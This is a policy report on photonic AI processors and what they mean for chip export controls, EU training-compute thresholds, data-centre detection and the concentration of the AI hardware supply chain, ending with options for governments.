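TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for the Chinese design company Sophgo, which passed the chips on to Huawei. A foundry can't easily tell from a design file how fast a chip will be, and a customer may lie about its speed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which relies on facts that manufacturers can check themselves. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) names two such facts, the process node and the number of transistors.

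Under the rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted AI chip. A designer approved by the US government can overcome the presumption by vouching for the chip's TPP and density. So can the foundry, or an approved packaging company, by confirming that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text skips 2028.)

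Lightmatter's package, with 12 nm control chips and 50 billion transistors, is over every limit, so the foundry would have to rely on the designer's word. The original list of 33 approved designers includes Nvidia, Alphabet and the AI chip start-up Cerebras, but no photonic processor company. Smaller designers based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries can get a temporary status instead. Until 31 December 2026, they only have to agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to the US government. After that, they must also have applied for approval, and the temporary status ends 180 days after the application.

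The rule can therefore burden a slow photonic processor that has modern control chips but not a much faster one whose electronics are all planar 28 nm. It also doesn't cover photonic cores shipped separately. A buyer could import the cores and join them to control chips elsewhere, much as the bureau feared buyers would do with electronic dies.

Foundries' obligation to follow the rule came into dispute in 2026. The rule depends on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by another January 2025 measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau said in May 2025 it would not enforce. John Moolenaar wrote to the bureau on 6 August 2026 that foundries might think non-enforcement extended to the licence requirement for their own exports (House Select Committee on China (2026)). They could then ship advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. As far as he knew, TSMC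 and the other foundries were still complying. He asked the bureau either to confirm the requirement in guidance or to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule formally and give foundries a separate licence requirement.

*Moolenaar* (2026), the announcement by the House Select Committee on China, calls the AI Diffusion Rule "rescinded", but the letter refers only to non-enforcement, and an unenforced rule is still law. The worldwide requirement was still on the control list six days after the letter. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had set a compliance date for foundries under this requirement, separate from the one for other exporters. The bureau later moved the deadline for temporary authorisation from April to December 2026, which would have been pointless if it considered the foundry rule no longer in force. The rule probably still applies, though a foundry facing a large order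 has a reason to prefer the view that it was rescinded.

### Chipmaking equipment

The controls on chipmaking equipment focus on factories that make advanced chips. For logic, that means chips made at 16 or 14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors. Photonic chips made at 65 to 130 nm and planar 28 nm control chips fall outside this definition. Older lithography machines that print features finer than 2.5 micrometres come under a separate entry, 3B991, whose rules for Chinese buyers are as lenient as those of 3A991. A Chinese company can therefore generally buy foreign tools for a photonic line without the licences that an advanced logic line would need.

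There are two important exceptions. The first is entry 3B001.a.2, which covers reactors that grow compound-semiconductor layers, including those in indium phosphide lasers. The second is the Entity List, which the United States uses to restrict buyers by name. It includes Huawei and the Nanjing Electronic Devices Institute, which has studied military uses of photonics, and the government refuses licences to supply them by default. A listing applies regardless of process node or TPP, so it is the most direct existing way to restrict a particular photonics company. It is less useful against a company that can get everything it needs inside China.

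### The 2024 request to control photonics

In October 2024, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to consider adding silicon photonics equipment and products to the control list and investigating leading Chinese photonics companies. They thought the list's existing entries probably did not cover photonic chips or hybrids of photonics and electronics. In their letter, which the committee published, they warned that photonics could make the 2022 chip rules irrelevant and create a new chokepoint in the supply chain.

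Part of the letter's case was weak. The letter repeated the unsupported claim that photonic chips could be 1,000 times faster. It also cited the president of the Beijing company Sintone, who said its production line could use equipment and materials already available in China. If he was right, American export controls could do little to stop the line.

An edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* from around 2001 already includes "optical integrated circuits" as a type of integrated circuit, and entry 4A004 covers optical computers. The two congressmen were therefore wrong to suggest that the list might not mention photonics equipment or products at all, but they had good reason to doubt that the AI chip entry applied to photonic processors.

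The bureau has since revised 3A090 several times. It added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and the foundry presumption in January 2025, and later extended 3A090.b to the United Arab Emirates. In August 2026 the entry still did not mention photonics. The letter also asked for investment in American photonics, and the Commerce Department has done more about that request, by redirecting part of GlobalFoundries' subsidy.

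### Thresholds on training compute

Some laws base their thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model rather than on chip speed. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

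The Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Computers typically store such a number as a whole number of fixed length and an exponent that scales it, as in 8 × 10⁻¹ for 0.8. The brightness of a beam is not in this format, so a strict reading could exclude optical multiplications. But that reading would also exclude electronic chips that multiply whole numbers, so the problem is not unique to photonic chips. And Lightmatter's number format, in which each block of numbers shares a scale, is close to floating point.

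The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make this loophole much smaller, because they let developers estimate compute in two ways. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of processors × seconds of training × peak operations per second × utilisation

The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens, the second formula gives about 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The result is the same whether GPUs or photonic processors do the multiplying. A developer who left the optical arithmetic out of the count would have to explain why the two methods disagreed.

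Photonic training is also far from the threshold under the hardware formula. At 40% utilisation, about 3,200 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision. Reaching the same total in the same time would take about 49,000 of Lightmatter's processors, and nobody has used them to train a large model.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used slightly broader wording and counted "integer or floating-point operations". A legislator who wanted to remove all doubt could refer to arithmetic operations of any kind.

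A more serious weakness, according to Ansari, is that the regulators cannot independently check the figures developers report. Photonic processors could make outside checks harder. Inspectors can estimate a data centre's computing from its electricity use, but an estimate based on GPUs would be wrong for hardware that uses a different amount of energy per operation. Another proposed method is to check whether multiply-adds make up a high share of a processor's instructions. If light does the multiplying, those operations may not appear in the instruction count.

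### Whether to amend the rules now

The best argument for acting early is that the bureau has been slow to close gaps before. After the October 2022 rule, it took a year to restrict other chips that were nearly as useful for training AI as those already covered. The bureau warned that even a six-month delay in the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile what they needed. If Q.ANT keeps to its roadmap, a photonic processor could reach the lowest threshold in 2028. Designers choose a process and a market years before they sell a chip, so they would benefit from knowing earlier whether they will need a licence.

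One argument for waiting is that an amendment would have almost nothing to restrict. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware-based governance, consider technical thresholds workable though always imperfect, and recommend monitoring and renegotiating them. Each extra clause also makes the rules harder to follow. Companies told the bureau that the 2022 rule was so complex that smaller exporters would either break it unknowingly or give up legal sales.

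A broad control on silicon photonics products, as the 2024 letter proposed, could do significant damage by restricting the American parts that InnoLight and Eoptolink put into modules for American data centres. China could respond by slowing export licences for indium phosphide. The control would also mostly affect optical links, whereas the loopholes in 3A090 concern processors.

Even a narrow amendment would be hard to draft. If the bureau deleted the word "digital", for example, the controls would cover ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, even though it can only do simple vision tasks. ACCEL has a stated speed of 4,600 trillion operations per second, nearly all of them performed by light passing through a fixed optical element. At 8 bits its TPP would be 36,800, more than twice the H100's. American companies that make similar optical sensors would also need licences. The 2022 rule would probably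 have excluded such devices because it required fast connections to other chips, but the current entry has no such condition.

A workable amendment would count only multiplications whose weights the user can change, and would use the bit length of the digital inputs. It would also need a rule for processors with no applicable die area, and it should cover processors built from separate parts. A narrow amendment is better than waiting because none of the photonic chips in the table above would need a new licence today, and lasers and optical modules would be unaffected. Covering processors built from separate parts is the most urgent change, because a machine like Lumai's could pass the 4,800 threshold without any advance in photonic chips.

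## What a changed supply chain would mean for governing AI compute

Export controls and training thresholds are both forms of compute governance, which means influencing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry and colleagues argue that this approach can work because large AI data centres are detectable, their owners can exclude people from using them, regulators can quantify their computing power by counting chips and operations, and only a few companies supply the hardware. Data and algorithms are much harder to govern, because anyone can easily copy a published algorithm.

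All four properties depend partly on the technology. Hwang warned in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that policy in this field must allow for a future "rewrite of our existing assumptions".

### Power and heat

AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting storage and cooling, according to Sastry and colleagues. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, and the equipment needed to remove it makes the building recognisable as a data centre.

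Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that power can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have large cooling towers. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

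More efficient hardware lets an owner fit more computing under the limit. By Nvidia's figures, 10 megawatts can now run 4,000 Rubin GPUs, which match about 35,000 H100s in 8-bit speed. A photonic processor ten times as efficient as Rubin would raise that to about 350,000 H100s. Today's photonic processors would not help an owner hide more computing, because even Lightmatter's is not clearly more efficient than Rubin.

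Optical links change total power use much less. Nvidia's co-packaged optics save 21 watts per connection. If a GPU has six connections, the saving is 126 watts, or about 5% of the 2,500 watts each Rubin GPU requires.

Photonics would therefore worsen an existing weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that someone is deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

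### Distance between linked chips

Fibre carries fast signals much further than copper, so an owner could split a cluster across several buildings. Twelve 8-megawatt buildings would together hold almost 100 megawatts of hardware, and each would be below the satellite limit.

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, which is a long delay for chips that share the work of a single layer of a model. The delay hardly matters when each building holds a full copy of the model and the buildings only combine their updates after each training step. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one update is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 1.6 trillion bits per second takes 0.7 seconds, and 10 kilometres of fibre adds only 0.00005 seconds.

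Software may do more than optics to spread training across distant sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that the computers in one project exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Such training also makes it less effective to cap cluster size by physically limiting the connections between chips, an enforcement idea that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

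An owner who splits a cluster across twelve sites leaves other traces, because each site needs its own grid connection and staff, and the sites need fibre between them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists power-grid analysis and human informants among the ways to find hidden data centres.

### Excluding users and counting operations

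The owner of a photonic processor can keep others from using it, just as a GPU owner can. But optical links may make refusing to sell new chips less effective. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. A buyer who can link many old chips gets more use out of a stockpile, as Huawei has done with dies from TSMC.

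Measuring a photonic processor's work is harder than measuring a GPU's, but still possible. Ansari notes that the H100 already has internal counters for its operations. Such a counter would miss multiplications that happen in light, but the control chip could count how often it sends a set of numbers through the optical core. Each pass through a 128 × 128 core performs 16,384 multiply-adds, and the owner cannot change the size of the core. The owner might still tamper with the counter, as with existing GPU counters. In Microsoft's optical computer, light circulates until the values settle, so there are no separate passes to count, and an inspector would have to estimate the work from the running time.

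### Whether concentration will last

Belfield thinks the concentration of the supply chain is "unlikely to change for the foreseeable future" because companies built the chain over decades at a cost of trillions of dollars, and several near-monopolies still earn high margins despite attempts to compete with them. He notes that many steps in the AI chip chain have one to three manufacturers, while each nuclear good under international export controls has 6 to 59. He thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies.

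For electronic chips, the evidence since 2024 supports him. ASML is still the only seller of EUV machines, the same three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC's share of the foundry market is still rising. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten also expected little dispersal in the coming years. Photonic processors are still too slow to have changed this.

His reasons apply less to a new technology than to direct competitors. ASML's decades of work on EUV protect it from other makers of EUV machines, but not from a processor that doesn't need EUV. The claim therefore depends on photonic processors remaining too weak to replace GPUs.

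Belfield's claim also has to hold for a long time, because the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. Ansari cites an estimate that security features inside chips need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. Belfield's claim looks safe until about 2030, but nobody can be confident about the decade after that.

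Belfield adds that the near-monopolies in AI chip production are all in the United States and allied countries. In photonics, however, China produces about half of the world's indium phosphide wafers, and Chinese companies make most optical modules. A supply chain that relies more on photonics could therefore stay just as concentrated while the United States loses some control over it and China gains some.

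### Three scenarios

| | Photonics remains an addition to GPUs | Photonic processors run models but rarely train them | Many older factories make capable processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power to restrict supply | Laser makers, Nvidia, TSMC and China | Makers of photonic processors and their lasers | Governments with older factories; suppliers of lasers and special wafers |
| Who loses it | Independent module makers | Nvidia and TSMC, in part | TSMC, ASML and the governments that license their exports |
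| Does existing oversight still work? | Mostly | For training, with large gaps elsewhere | Mainly for memory and large data centres |

If photonics remains an addition to GPUs, nearly all AI computing will still depend on TSMC and the three memory makers, so regulators can track and restrict chips much as they do now. They will need to pay more attention to whole clusters, because good links between chips make weak chips more useful. Photonics is still an addition to GPUs in 2026, and the published performance of photonic processors gives little reason to expect that to change in the next two or three years.

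Photonic processors that only run models could still have a large effect on training. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates that running models takes 80% to 90% of AI computing at Nvidia's customers and Amazon's cloud division. Suppose the figure is 80% and photonic processors handle three-quarters of that work, freeing 60% of all GPUs. If their owners use them for training, the share of GPUs that train models rises from 20% to 80%, which quadruples training capacity without any new GPUs. China would benefit especially, because it has few advanced GPUs to divide between the two tasks.

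Training and running a model also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. Producing the attempts is the same work as running a finished model, so photonic processors could do it. Some models may also be dangerous enough that regulators need to control who runs them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect such controls to be more invasive than limits on training (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

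If many older factories could make capable processors, hidden factories would be a more serious concern. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A photonic line as small as Q.ANT's would be easier to hide, so a good enough photonic processor would undermine their view.

Oversight would then look more like nuclear export controls, which cover dozens of manufacturers. More governments would have to agree, but it could still work, since large data centres would still be visible and high-bandwidth memory would probably still come from a few companies. Governments could also rely less on controlling hardware. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, because they are few and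 easy to identify in law. That would work with any kind of chip, but only for companies within the law's reach.

### Control and diversity of supply

A concentrated supply chain gives regulators a few places to apply rules, but it has serious drawbacks for everyone else. TSMC can raise prices because its customers have no alternative supplier. China can use export licences for indium phosphide to pressure American and Taiwanese optics companies, as Yang (2026) describes in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*. The United States can put similar pressure on countries that need its chips. Sudden restrictions can also hurt the country that imposes them, as Li (2026) warns in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*.

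Supporters of compute governance acknowledge part of this problem. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among its risks. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says people will find a way around any single point of control. It advises American allies and other middle powers to diversify their digital infrastructure so they don't depend entirely on decisions in Washington.

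Simple arithmetic shows how much diversity costs in control. Supply stops completely only if every supplier stops, but a control fails if even one supplier evades it. For n independent suppliers,

chance that all stop = qⁿ

chance that at least one evades the rules = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

q is the chance that a given supplier stops in a year, and p is the chance that it evades the rules. The table uses an assumed value of 5% for both.

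| Suppliers | All stop | At least one evades the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 40% |

Adding a second supplier removes most of the risk of a complete stoppage and only doubles the risk of evasion. Going from two suppliers to ten adds almost no further protection and quadruples the risk of evasion. In practice, a small second supplier can't replace a large one, and suppliers that share a toolmaker or a government are not independent. Still, by this calculation, two or three large suppliers in different countries that cooperate on controls are better than either a monopoly or a market with dozens of producers.

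Strict controls meant to preserve a monopoly could also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation. CSIS suggested in 2024 that American controls might likewise lead China to put more resources into photonics.

### What governments could do

Rules for AI compute could measure performance in a way that applies to any type of chip. Scher and colleagues propose measuring groups of AI chips by their equivalent in H100s, and would require monitoring of any group above 16 H100 equivalents. The same measure could cover optical processors, though this is an inference from their proposal. Regulators would have to pay for tests, because manufacturers' peak speeds don't show how well a photonic processor runs a real model. The main objection is that no single number fairly compares a GPU with a device that does only one kind of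 operation well. But governments can agree on an imperfect measure before any photonic processor is fast enough to matter, when few companies have a reason to fight it.

**Reporting by photonic foundries.** Belfield and others propose registries for advanced AI chips. These could also cover photonic foundries, though that is an inference from their proposal. According to Li (2026), in *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers*, American regulators already ask similar questions about communications equipment, and their rules for it increasingly cover chips, production sites and control of the supply chain.

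A useful rule would have to separate photonic processors from the far more numerous chips for optical links. To tell them apart, foundries could count the adjustable optical elements in each design. A chip for an eight-channel module needs about eight modulators, while PACE holds 4,096 weights and each of Lightmatter's cores holds 16,384. A threshold of 1,000 elements would exempt most link chips. Foundries would have to add the count to their design checks and protect customers' secrets. A designer could evade the rule by splitting a processor across many small chips, so foundries would also have to report large orders of identical chips.

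**Monitoring laser sales.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes using information from data-centre suppliers to find hidden sites. Extending this to laser sales is this report's inference. Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 18 optical modules per processor. At that ratio, a cluster of 10,000 processors would need 180,000 modules, an order large enough to notice. But laser makers mostly sell to module makers, so their records would often show only a factory in China or Thailand, not where the modules went. Monitoring would be weak unless China took part, and it would expose confidential information about many ordinary telecoms customers.

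**Allied coordination.** Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met agreed safety standards. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment since 2022, according to the American Action Forum, a US think tank. Judging by where the suppliers are, photonics would require different partners, including France for wafers, Israel and Singapore for foundries, and Germany for reactors used to make lasers. Members would lose sales and have to trust Washington to keep its policy steady. Chatham House points out that the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 while Congress was trying to tighten chip controls. China could still retaliate against an alliance that excluded it by restricting supplies of indium phosphide.

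Governments could direct more of their photonics subsidies to second suppliers of indium phosphide wafers and lasers. They already subsidise photonic foundries, and Chatham House supports diversification in general, but this specific proposal is an inference from cost. Expanding wafer production costs a small fraction of what a leading-edge chip factory does, so the same subsidy would cover a much larger share of the expense. The new suppliers could fail when the shortage ends and established companies cut their prices. Governments could reduce this risk with long-term purchase commitments, and could require the companies they fund to report their sales.

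**Scrutiny of supply agreements.** Sastry and colleagues note that competition authorities have looked at ways to increase competition in chips and cloud computing. This report infers that the same work could extend to lasers. NVIDIA describes its agreement with Lumentum as nonexclusive (NVIDIA, 2026) and uses the same word for its deal with Coherent. Both agreements also give NVIDIA rights to future capacity, which could have much the same effect as exclusivity while lasers are scarce.

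An investigation would take up officials' time and create uncertainty for both companies. It could also discourage the advance payments that help build new capacity. A ban on such agreements would therefore probably do more harm than good. Authorities could instead require large buyers to disclose how much capacity they have reserved and to release what they don't use.
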